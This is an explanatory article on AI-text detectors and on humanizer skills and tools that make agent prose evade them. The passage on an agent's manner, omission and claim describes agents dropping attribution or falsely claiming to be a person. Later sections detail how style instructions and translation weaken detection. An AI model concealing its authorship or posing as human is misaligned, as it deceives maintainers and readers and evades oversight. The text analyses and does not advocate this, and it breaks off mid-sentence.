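# Whether agents instructed to sound human defeat AI authorship detection and disclosure

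## What does it mean to instruct an agent to sound human?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. A chatbot uses such a model to answer messages one after another. An agent uses it to carry out a task in several steps with tools. It can read files, run programs, write code and submit the result to a software project, often without anyone watching each step. Agents also write a lot of prose along the way, including emails, documentation and notes explaining code changes. Readers have learned to notice some of the recurring patterns in this prose, companies sell software that looks for them, and developers and users have begun instructing agents to avoid them.

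A reader can learn that a machine wrote something through detection or disclosure. Detection means inferring this from the text or from the conduct around it. Disclosure is a statement by the writer, the tool or the tool's maker. One common form is the attribution trailer, a line at the end of a code change's description that names a co-author or tool. Detection matters most where disclosure is missing, because it doesn't need the writer's cooperation.

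Detection from text borrows from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars have long used to identify the authors of disputed works. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it to settle the authorship of twelve of the *Federalist Papers*. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) uses several measures that take almost no computing. The type-token ratio, for example, divides the number of different words by the total, so a 200-word message with 120 different words scores 0.6. Others are the spread of sentence lengths and the number of hedges ("perhaps", "might") per thousand words. On average, AI text repeats words more, varies sentence length less, and has fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, but a careful person writing a formal report may well match the AI pattern on every measure. Most current detectors instead use trained models or measures of how predictable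 the wording is.

Adversarial stylometry means deliberately changing one's own writing style so that stylometry fails. An agent instructed to sound human does something similar, but the style it hides is a model's.

### Manner, omission and claim

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in an open-source project and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or refuse. Its instructions might ask for a short, plain description without the inflated wording common in chatbot writing. These instructions concern only style. The description can still end with a trailer naming the agent, so the maintainers know where it came from.

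The description might instead have no trailer or other mention of AI. Nothing in it is false, but the maintainers can't learn from it that AI was involved. Whether that wrongs them depends on whether a rule or a fair expectation called for disclosure. The "undercover mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example.

Or the agent might claim in the description to be a person. It might do this blatantly, by inventing a developer with a name and a biography, or by replying "no, I wrote this myself" when a maintainer asks. A milder version is to remark that it ran into the bug at work last week. In both cases, the maintainers receive a false disclosure.

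A human-like manner, omission of AI authorship and a claim to be a person can occur separately. People often paste obviously mechanical text into a form without saying where it came from, and an agent can write like a colleague but sign as an agent. A human-like manner weakens detection without affecting disclosure, and omission does the reverse, so a reader loses both only when the two are combined. A claim to be a person then gives that reader a reason to stop looking.

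Microsoft's guidance separates the first two. In *The role of undetectable AI humanizers*, Microsoft describes humanized text as easier to read and closer to natural communication, but adds that it does not replace disclosure where rules require it. Microsoft also distinguishes rewriting, which changes the wording, from humanizing, which adds voice and may add a brief anecdote. Adding an anecdote starts to move from manner to claim, because it implies that someone had the experience.

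### How an agent acquires the manner

The easiest way to make an agent sound human is to give it a style instruction, meaning any direction about how its text should read. The instruction can be one line in a prompt or a long file of rules. A writer for Fast Company (2025) pasted Wikipedia's entire list of signs of AI writing into a chatbot's prompt and found the drafts noticeably better. This is one journalist's opinion, not a test, but it shows how little effort the method takes.

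A skill is a file of such rules that an agent loads when a task calls for it, so nobody has to paste them in again. Some skills also accept a sample of the user's earlier writing, and the agent copies its sentence lengths, word choice and punctuation. In adversarial stylometry, copying a particular writer's style is called imitation, as opposed to obfuscation, which only hides one's own style.

A humanizer is any tool, prompt or skill that rewrites machine text so that it reads as human-written. Commercial humanizers work on text that has already been generated, and their sellers usually advertise a lower chance that a detector will flag the result. Scribbr, a proofreading company, offers both an *AI Humanizer* and an AI detector.

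These rewrites make text less accurate. *DAMAGE* (2025), an audit of humanizers, found that many poor ones inserted nonsense phrases and made-up citations. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used a program to check whether numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks survived in the outputs of 11 commercial tools, taken from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. Every tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most losses were reworded quotations, many of them sample phrasings that could be altered without making anything false. But 10 of the 11 tools also altered at least one number or name in a fifth or more of the documents. Each tool had only 20 eligible documents, so the ranking between tools means little, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

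The last route is further training, which builds the human-sounding style into the model itself. Wang and colleagues also tested an open 12-billion-parameter model that its maker released for humanizing text. On US federal agency prose, it kept at least 97% of numbers and names, far better than most of the commercial tools, but the comparison is loose because the source texts differed. It also reworded about two thirds or more of the quoted passages, even though its own prompt told it to leave every quotation unchanged.

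### The humanizer skill and the list behind it

The best-known skill of this kind began as Wikipedia editors' defence against AI-generated text. Editors who had noticed a run of unnatural prose formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with unsourced and poorly written machine text, as 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reported. The group has tracked such text since late 2023, according to The Decoder, and its fullest resource is an advice page of recurring signs, with real examples from articles and drafts.

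Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* is a field guide for finding undisclosed AI text. Its editors attribute most of the signs to models drifting towards statistically likely phrases, which replaces specific facts with generic praise. In their example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". They caution that people write this way too, since models learned from people, that the signs vary between models, and that nobody should rely on detection software alone. They also ask editors not to simply remove the signs, because "that could just make detection harder". They consider the real problems to be the underlying invented sources and unsupported claims. An earlier wording quoted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia* makes the same point, that polished machine text may lack the surface defects and still have the deeper ones.

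On 18 January 2026 Siqi Chen, who uses the name blader on the code-sharing site GitHub, created *Humanizer*, which credits the Wikipedia page and converts its observations into editing rules for an agent. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) covered the skill three days later as a plugin for Claude Code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, on the day Chen created the project. By early March a directory entry showed 7,300 stars.

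The rules cover signs in content, such as inflated importance, advertising language and opinions credited to unnamed experts, and in grammar and vocabulary, such as overused words and the habit of grouping things in threes. Others cover formatting (dashes, boldface, emojis), padding, excessive hedging, and scraps of chatbot conversation left in a finished text. An early version had 24 patterns and a later one 29. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, added five more and installs the resulting version of Chen's *Humanizer* by default. Hermes loads the skill when a user asks for it rather than keeping it always active, but its developers also direct the agent to apply the rules to its own release notes and pull request descriptions. They note that its ordinary voice already leaves out most of the patterns.

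Most of these instructions concern style, and many are advice any editor would give, but two parts go beyond style. The rules on leftover conversation remove phrases like "I hope this helps" and remarks about the limits of a model's training data. Such phrases accidentally disclose that a model wrote the text, and are often the plainest evidence a reader gets. Cutting them is ordinary editing if the text properly states its origin, and an omission if it does not. Chen also asks the agent to add personality, with opinions and the first person where it fits. In the worked example, the narrator of the finished text had stopped paying attention and accepted faulty code suggestions, and talks to other developers about their habits. A user who had that experience could honestly sign the text, but an agent that writes it unprompted makes a small claim to be a person. None of the 34 patterns covers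 attribution trailers or what an agent should answer when someone asks whether it is an agent.

Readers disagree about what sounds human, including whether personality does. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors placed on suspected AI text with 74 surveys of school and university students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion or opinion, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional, opinionated prose. Some students cited errors as a sign of AI, and others cited the absence of errors. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. If so, no single set of rules can make text sound human everywhere. Chen's rules remove the puffery that bothers Wikipedia editors and add the opinions that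 the students found missing. They also list reading "like a Wikipedia article" among the signs of soulless writing.

The list keeps changing, partly because of the people who use it. Sixty-six editors both edited the page and placed tags, so the signs they notice go into the list, and later editors take their wording from it. Morgenstern and colleagues measured the effect with Heaps' law, which relates the number of different terms *V* to the number of words *N* as *V = KN^β*, where β is near 1 if nearly every word is new and near 0 if the vocabulary has stopped growing. Reasons that cited the list had a β of 0.44, against 0.60 for those that did not, so the list narrows what editors name. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that cited any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, as editors increasingly linked only to a noticeboard of pages the community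 had already noticed. Three editors placed most of the tags, but the same shift appeared without them, later and more weakly. Editors who link to the noticeboard may still have looked at the prose, but the public record now contains less for a copied list of rules to work from.

### Why people want it

The simplest reason to instruct an agent to sound human is to get better prose. Inflated claims and vague attributions waste a reader's time whether a person or an agent wrote them, and a maintainer with forty pull requests to read has good reason to prefer plain writing.

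Other people want the text to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal writing, such as wedding vows or an apology, until the drafts matched their own style. By a statistical measure of style, the edits moved the drafts towards each person's unaided writing and away from the model's, but the drafts remained much closer to the model's. The participants nevertheless judged the edited drafts to be as representative of their style as text they had written alone. Someone can therefore sincerely present a text as being in their own voice while it still carries traces that software can find.

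A model helps people write fluently in a second language, and a humanizer gives them some protection from being suspected of using AI. Microsoft acknowledges that detectors sometimes misjudge writers whose first language is not English. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which accuracy was 96% on human-written text but 76% on people's own writing after machine translation into English. Someone who drafts in Polish and machine-translates the text therefore has reason to fear being wrongly flagged.

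Fear of prejudice isn't limited to language. Some of the Vermont students read the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down of the other speaker's attitude that had little to do with who wrote the words. Wikipedia's editors note that writers may change how they write to avoid such accusations. Someone who used an agent within the rules may also expect readers to discount good work once they know an agent was involved.

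Another motive is evasion. *AI로 과제해도 걸릴 일 없다?* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, describes American students using TikTok and YouTube to share ways to hide AI use in coursework. Besides humanizers, they use "autotypers", programs that enter text slowly or mix in typing errors so that the record of the typing also looks human. Since March 2026, Wikipedia has prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for copyediting one's own writing and for translation, so anyone who humanizes a generated article for it is evading a ban. Outsiders can't tell from a file of style rules which of these motives led someone to install it, because the file looks the same in each case.

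### Two kinds of error, and why the mix matters

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses the standard definitions of a detector's two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-written, and the false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. Disguising machine-written text affects the false negative rate.

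Suppose a project receives 1,000 contributions, each from a different contributor, and 300 are machine-written. A detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate catches 270 of the 300 and wrongly flags 7 of the 700 people who wrote their own text. If disguise raises the false negative rate to 60%, the detector catches 120, misses 180, and still flags the same 7 people. The only change the maintainers see in its output is fewer flags, which they could easily take as good news.

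The result also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 are, the same detector at its original strength catches 18 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human-written texts, or 1%. More than a third of the texts it flags were therefore written by people. Disguise raises that share because it reduces the number of correct flags without reducing the number of false ones.

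| Machine-written, of 1,000 | False negative rate | Caught | Missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 270 | 30 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 60% | 120 | 180 | 7 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 18 | 2 | about 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 12 | about 10 | 55% |

In general, if *p* is the share of machine-written texts, the share of flags that are correct is

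$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

A maintainer who suspects disguise can make the detector stricter, but a stricter detector also falsely accuses more people. Jabarian and Imas describe this trade-off and suggest that whoever sets the policy first cap the type of error they can least tolerate, then compare detectors under that cap. If the project with 300 machine-written contributions let its false positive rate rise to 5% to catch some of the disguised ones, it would wrongly flag 35 people instead of 7.

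The share of pages that are machine-written also affects how often human judges' tags are wrong. Wikipedia's page cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI articles correctly about 90% of the time. According to the page, if such readers tag ten pages, about one tag is probably wrong. That holds only if half the pages they read are machine-written. Among 1,000 pages, 20 of them machine-written, a reader who is right 90% of the time on both kinds would tag 18 machine-written pages and 98 human ones.

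## How do detectors recognise machine-written text?

Software that judges a text by its words alone gives the text a score and compares it with a threshold. The score can come from a language model's probabilities, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or counts of stylistic features. Human readers weigh some of the same signals without calculating a score. A style instruction easily changes vocabulary, punctuation and sentence rhythm, but other signals may remain, so one method may detect a text that another misses.

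### Probability tests

Since a language model writes by choosing mostly likely words, a similar model will usually give its output high probabilities. People choose unlikely words more often. Perplexity puts a number on this. If a model assigns the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N* to the *N* words of a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

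Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. The text is as predictable as if each word were chosen from 2.83 equally likely words. If the last word had a probability of 0.01 instead, the product would be 1/1,600 and the perplexity 6.32, so one unlikely word more than doubles the perplexity. Detectors do this calculation over tokens, the words and word fragments that models work with, and usually report the logarithm of the perplexity.

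The simplest test flags a text as machine-written if its perplexity falls below a threshold. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the commercial detector GPTZero originally combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text. Human writing tends to mix predictable stretches with surprising ones, while machine text is more even.

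Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer combines words that are very unlikely to appear together without that prompt, so a perplexity test classifies it as human writing.

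One way round this is to compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, did it in three steps:

1. Blank out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and have a second model fill the gaps. Repeat this to get 100 variants.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every variant under the model suspected of writing the text.
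3. Subtract the variants' average from the original's score.

DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much they lower its probability under a language model. A model picks likely words, so almost any change to its text lowers the probability, and the average drop is large. Changes to a person's text can raise or lower the probability, so the average drop is near zero. Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, where 0.5 is guessing. On fake news generated by the open model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier probability test. However, it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT.

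Hans and colleagues avoided this by using two openly available models, neither of which needs to have written the text. Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how unlikely that model finds the other model's predictions at each point in the same text:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{PPL}}{\log \text{X-PPL}}$$

A strange topic raises both numbers, so it has little effect on their ratio. The capybara passage had unusually high perplexity, but its ratio was 0.73, well under the 0.901 threshold, so Binoculars correctly flagged it. Overall, the method caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Researchers still use it as a yardstick. *SPADE* (2026) runs it with newer pairs of models, alongside a faster successor to DetectGPT.

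A style instruction changes which words are likely, but the model still picks words that are likely given the instruction. Hans and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model, to avoid robotic wording, to write like Carl Sagan, and to write like a pirate. The pirate voice reduced detection the most, but their detector, Binoculars, still caught only one percentage point fewer texts. These were one-line instructions to a model from 2023, with no attempt to evade detection, and Binoculars performed much worse against later models with longer instructions.

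### Trained classifiers

Most current commercial detectors are trained classifiers. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes them as learning a statistical boundary between texts labelled "human" and texts labelled "AI", without reconstructing how anyone produced the texts. Developers adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels, rather than giving it a list of signs to look for, so it may rely on patterns that nobody has named.

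The choice of examples therefore matters. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the machine texts were essays, a network could get every label right by recognising essays. Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector Pangram, paired each human text with a machine-written counterpart they call a synthetic mirror. For a review of a business, they asked a model for a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. Some prompts also included the opening sentences of the human text, which pushes the model towards that writer's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. They removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the machine texts, since a network would otherwise learn to look only for those.

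They drew on about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to limit the amount of machine text. Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per kind of writing, because most texts were too easy. So they ran the half-trained classifier over the rest of the collection and collected human texts it wrongly flagged. They made a mirror for each, added both to the training set and trained again. This cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on about four million held-out documents.

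The classifier outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. Emi and Spero compare detectors by setting each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, then counting the machine texts it catches. Jabarian and Imas also tried the threshold that maximises the gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. That works well if missing a machine text is as harmful as flagging a human one, which is rarely true when the result is used to accuse someone.

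Emi and Spero give two reasons for abandoning probability tests. One is that famous texts look machine-made because models have nearly memorised them. Binoculars has this problem too. It gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, and it classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. The other reason is that detectors must estimate probabilities with weaker models than the ones that wrote the text. Pangram Labs sells the alternative, a trained classifier, but independent results also favour it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested detectors on 30 undisguised articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. Pangram caught all of them and Binoculars 73%. GPTZero, by then also a classifier, caught 77%, so the approach alone doesn't explain Pangram's lead.

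These classifiers mostly respond to the style that companies train into chatbots. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into a polite assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave base and post-trained versions of the same models the same human-written openings and kept continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. All of these texts were machine-written, so a low score from either detector is weak evidence of a human author.

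Instructions to sound human may help text evade the classifier because they try to remove the AI assistant's usual manner. But a writer who bans a list of known habits can't tell what else the classifier has learned to detect, and the classifier was already trained on machine texts steered towards human styles.

### Counts of stylistic features

Counting features of the text is the oldest detection method and the easiest to check by hand. The simplest features to count are typographic marks and stock phrases. *SV-Detect* (2026) trained a simple classifier on little more than em dashes, curly quotation marks, ellipsis characters, polished stock wording and leftovers from prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. These features are very informative, but a single line of instructions can forbid them.

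Grammatical patterns are harder to forbid in an instruction because fewer people notice them. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a comparison of 66 linguistic features in which assistants used present participial clauses ("the team met on Monday, *raising* several concerns") two to five times as often as people. They also turned verbs into nouns 1.5 to 2 times as often. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific prose paraphrased by a model had more negations and adverbial clauses, and fewer conjunctions and dates.

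Other features are properties of the whole text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) computed 14 features for 45,000 human and machine texts, covering eight models and five kinds of writing. Two features consistently separated the groups. These were lexical diversity and entropy, which is high when a text spreads its use evenly over many words. Machine texts averaged two standard deviations above human ones on diversity and one above on entropy. How useful the other 12 features were depended heavily on the model and the kind of writing. A writer can follow a rule like "no em dashes" in each sentence, but can't see the whole text's entropy while writing one.

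These statistics don't hold for all machine text, though. *Can Humans Detect AI?* reported the opposite pattern, with AI text repeating words more. The difference could come from the models, the genres or the length of the texts, since any text becomes less diverse as it gets longer. Shan and colleagues' classifier was more than 90% accurate for seven of the eight models but only 79% accurate for the largest, GPT-OSS 120B. Human text lightly edited by AI didn't show the joint rise in the two main features that fully generated text did, and the counts were much worse at distinguishing it from untouched human text.

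Style rules have even less to do with the order of ideas. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human and AI stories using only narrative choices, such as how much the characters drive events and whether the story is told out of order. A classifier without style features performed over 97% as well as one with them. The AI stories were more alike than the human ones. The result may not apply to what agents mostly write, such as pull request descriptions, which have little plot, but it shows that machine text can keep its structure when its style changes.

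### What human readers notice

Russell and colleagues hired nine people to read articles, half written by humans and half by commercial models, and to explain each verdict. The four who rarely used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet they were confident in their verdicts. The five who used models for writing all the time caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, with no training. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Five people are a small sample, and the models date from 2024, but the gap between the groups is too large to be luck.

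The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, including the "not only … but also" construction and lists of exactly three things. They also mentioned grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%), quotations (22%) and clarity (20%). They knew which words models overuse, whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word and any neutral tone. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the reverse is true.

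Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it, to see which cues would remain. The experts then cited vocabulary in 42% of correct explanations, down from 57%. They still noticed things that nobody had thought to list, such as people's titles ("Dr.", "Prof.") appearing far more often than journalists use them. Four of the five experts stayed accurate. The fifth, who had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, missed every machine-written article in the batch. Cues about content survived better than cues about wording. In earlier rounds the experts had noticed that every person quoted in an article spoke in the same voice, or that each quotation came at the end of its paragraph, and a rule about word choice doesn't change those patterns.

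### Why short texts are harder

Most scores are averages over tokens, and an average over few tokens swings more. With a quarter of the tokens, the spread of scores doubles. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold set on texts of length *n₀* and then used on texts of length *n*:

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

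Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. A 1% false positive rate means *z* = 2.33. Suppose a detector's maker sets that threshold at 200 tokens and a customer uses it on 50. The square root of 50/200 is one half, so the threshold is 1.16 standard deviations from the average human score and the false positive rate is 12.2%.

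Janga and Zhan then tested Binoculars on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on text from two small open models, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. Keeping one threshold for all lengths accuses many people. Resetting it at each length keeps the rate at about 5%, but then the detector misses most machine text:

| Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged, with the threshold set at 200 tokens | Machine texts caught, with the threshold reset for each length |
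|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Detectors can also miss short machine-written texts. When a plain probability test applied a threshold set for 200-token texts to 10-token texts, it missed nearly all the machine-written ones. It flagged only 1% of the human ones, because short human texts score as less predictable. The test would need about 1,100 tokens, or several pages of a pull request discussion, to catch 80% of machine texts.

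Classifiers also do worse on short texts, though how much worse depends on their training. On 50-word human texts in Kazakh, the detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) had a false positive rate of 26.9%. Training the detector on short excerpts halved that rate, and setting a separate threshold for short texts brought it down to 1.3%, with the detector still catching 67% of short machine texts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram stayed largely accurate below 50 words, but its commercial rivals did not. An agent's commit notes and review comments are often shorter than 50 words.

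### How people get wrongly flagged

In 2023, second-language writing became the best-known case of human text being mistaken for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that seven detectors labelled more than half of a set of essays from an English proficiency exam as AI-generated, but classified American eighth-graders' essays almost perfectly. The exam essays used a narrower range of words and so had low perplexity. False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, and rose when they had it simplify the American ones.

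Better training can remove much of detectors' bias against second-language writers. Emi and Spero included 165,000 second-language texts in their collection, and by the company's own figures, Pangram flagged none of 91 second-language exam essays and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free, downloadable detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest probability tests. A test that flags everything is probably using a threshold set for another kind of text, but a student accused on the basis of its result would have no way of knowing that.

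Park and colleagues also tested versions corrected by human editors, which changed the style but kept the author and content the same. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Polishing a text therefore doesn't make every detector more likely to flag it, and a writer can't tell whether editing will reduce the risk without knowing which detector the reader will use.

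Light editing by a language model can make detectors flag a text they would otherwise pass. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash had lightly refined the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Scores on recent abstracts rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, against 2% in chemistry. Some of those theologians may have used AI, so these flags can't all be counted as mistakes.

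*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even minimal edits by a model raised the use of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Whether a flag on such a text is false depends on what the rule forbids. The flag is correct if the rule forbids undisclosed AI use, but if it forbids having a machine do the work, the flag wrongly accuses a second-language author who wrote every argument and asked for help with the grammar. *SnapJudge* (2026) tries to separate these cases by sorting text into human, AI-polished and AI-generated, and reports only the last as AI. In its tests on peer reviews, it classified at most 3% of AI-polished reviews and 90 to 100% of AI-written ones as AI-generated.

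Detectors can still mistake formulaic human writing for machine-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) surveys work in which detectors produced many false flags on the literature reviews in academic papers, presumably because these reviews follow a set pattern. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises the same worry about autistic writers, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. It also points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, whereas an AI detector returns only a label and a probability, which gives an accused writer nothing specific to rebut.

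## What happened when people tried to disguise their writing style?

Writers were hiding their style from stylometrists long before language models existed. The usual example is a whistleblower, like the hypothetical employee in *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) who posts an anonymous letter about abuses at her company. She conceals her internet address, but her employer has only about 100 staff and keeps their emails and reports, so he can compare the letter with everyone's writing. To stay anonymous, she also has to change how she writes.

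Research on disguising writing style began around 2006. In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon tested the disputed *Federalist Papers*, which most studies credit to James Madison. They altered the word frequencies that a standard attribution method reads, by the equivalent of about 14 words in every 1,000, and the method credited Alexander Hamilton instead. They never edited the essays themselves, and according to a 2023 survey, *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, it remains unclear whether the technique works on real sentences.

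### Forty-five writers and Cormac McCarthy

Brennan and colleagues asked people to disguise their writing style. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them three dollars, plus two more for following the guidelines. Each participant submitted at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. The task took about an hour. The researchers kept 45 of the 100 submissions.

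For the obfuscation passage, participants described their neighbourhood as if for a college application while trying to hide who they were, without being told how. For the imitation passage, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style and in the third person. For machine translation, which needed no effort from the writer, Brennan and colleagues used Google's or Microsoft's translator to turn passages by 12 earlier volunteers into German, Japanese or both in turn, and then back into English.

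Brennan and colleagues tried to identify the writers with three attribution systems trained on each participant's existing writing. A neural network used only nine measures, such as average sentence length and syllables per word. Another system used vocabulary and gave most weight to words with many synonyms, on the theory that choosing "verdant" over its alternatives reveals a personal habit. The most thorough, a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates categories), used 557 features, 403 of them the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". For each of eight group sizes from 5 to 40, they drew 1,000 random groups of candidates and averaged the results.

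On undisguised writing, the neural network identified the right author 63% of the time with five candidates (chance is 20%) and 25% of the time with forty (chance is 2.5%). The other two systems did much better. The support vector machine was still right about 83% of the time with all 45 authors.

Disguise removed most of this accuracy. On obfuscated passages, the neural network and the synonym method did about as well as guessing, and the support vector machine did only somewhat better. Imitation reduced accuracy to around chance, and sometimes below it, which can happen because imitators consistently shift towards someone else's style. When Brennan and colleagues added McCarthy to the candidates, the systems attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The support vector machine made that mistake about half as often as the others.

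Machine translation disguised style much less effectively. The synonym method correctly attributed 84.5% of the untranslated passages, and still attributed 75% after Google had translated them through both German and Japanese. The other two systems' accuracy fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% with one intermediate language. Translation also garbled the text. A line of McCarthy's about how the things you put into your head stay there forever came back beginning "You are dead, that there always is set".

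Many participants said afterwards that they had disguised their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and their passages did have shorter words and sentences. As a result, many of them ended up with a similar plain style. Other people's disguised passages were repeatedly attributed to a few participants, presumably because those participants already wrote that way. Early AI detectors made a similar mistake when they classified second-language writers' work as AI-generated.

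### The missing control group

In Brennan and colleagues' experiment, the disguised texts differed from the undisguised ones in subject as well as style. The undisguised texts were people's old essays and reports, which often shared a subject, while the disguised ones were about a neighbourhood or a day. A system that had partly learned to recognise writers by their subjects would do worse on the disguised texts even if the writers had made no attempt to disguise their style.

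Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first repeated the analysis on the original texts and got nearly the same numbers. They then reran the experiment with participants they recruited in 2019. This time everyone wrote the neighbourhood essay, and the researchers assigned the instructions at random. Twenty-seven people had to hide their style, 17 had to imitate McCarthy, and 21 received no instruction about style.

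With ten candidates, the support vector machine correctly attributed about 40% of undisguised essays and about 20% of essays written with either kind of disguise, compared with 10% for guessing. Disguise therefore works, and it removed about two thirds of the system's advantage over guessing. But even on undisguised essays, the system was far less accurate than in 2012, so part of the drop in the original figures must have had another cause, most likely the change of subject. Wang, Juola and Riddell conclude that the 2012 study overstated the defences because it had no control group. Their own groups are small, with one essay making up 4 to 6% of a group, so the 20% is also a rough figure.

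This time obfuscation worked better than imitation, reversing the 2012 ranking. One proposed explanation is that Cormac McCarthy is easier to imitate in a third-person account of a day than in a description of a neighbourhood. Imitation also depends on talent, which varies among paid participants.

Machine translation improved the most. In the first study it was barely useful, but now it lowered accuracy about as much as imitating a novelist did, and it mostly kept the meaning. This comparison is loose because the two translation tests used different texts. Between the studies, Google had replaced its translation software with a neural network. The new version still copied some misspellings, such as "optomistic", when text was translated into German and back.

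### Traces of the disguise

A reader who can't work out who wrote a text may still be able to tell that the writer was hiding. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, trained a classifier to sort passages by 68 writers into regular, imitated and obfuscated. They scored it with the F-measure, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the target texts that the classifier finds):

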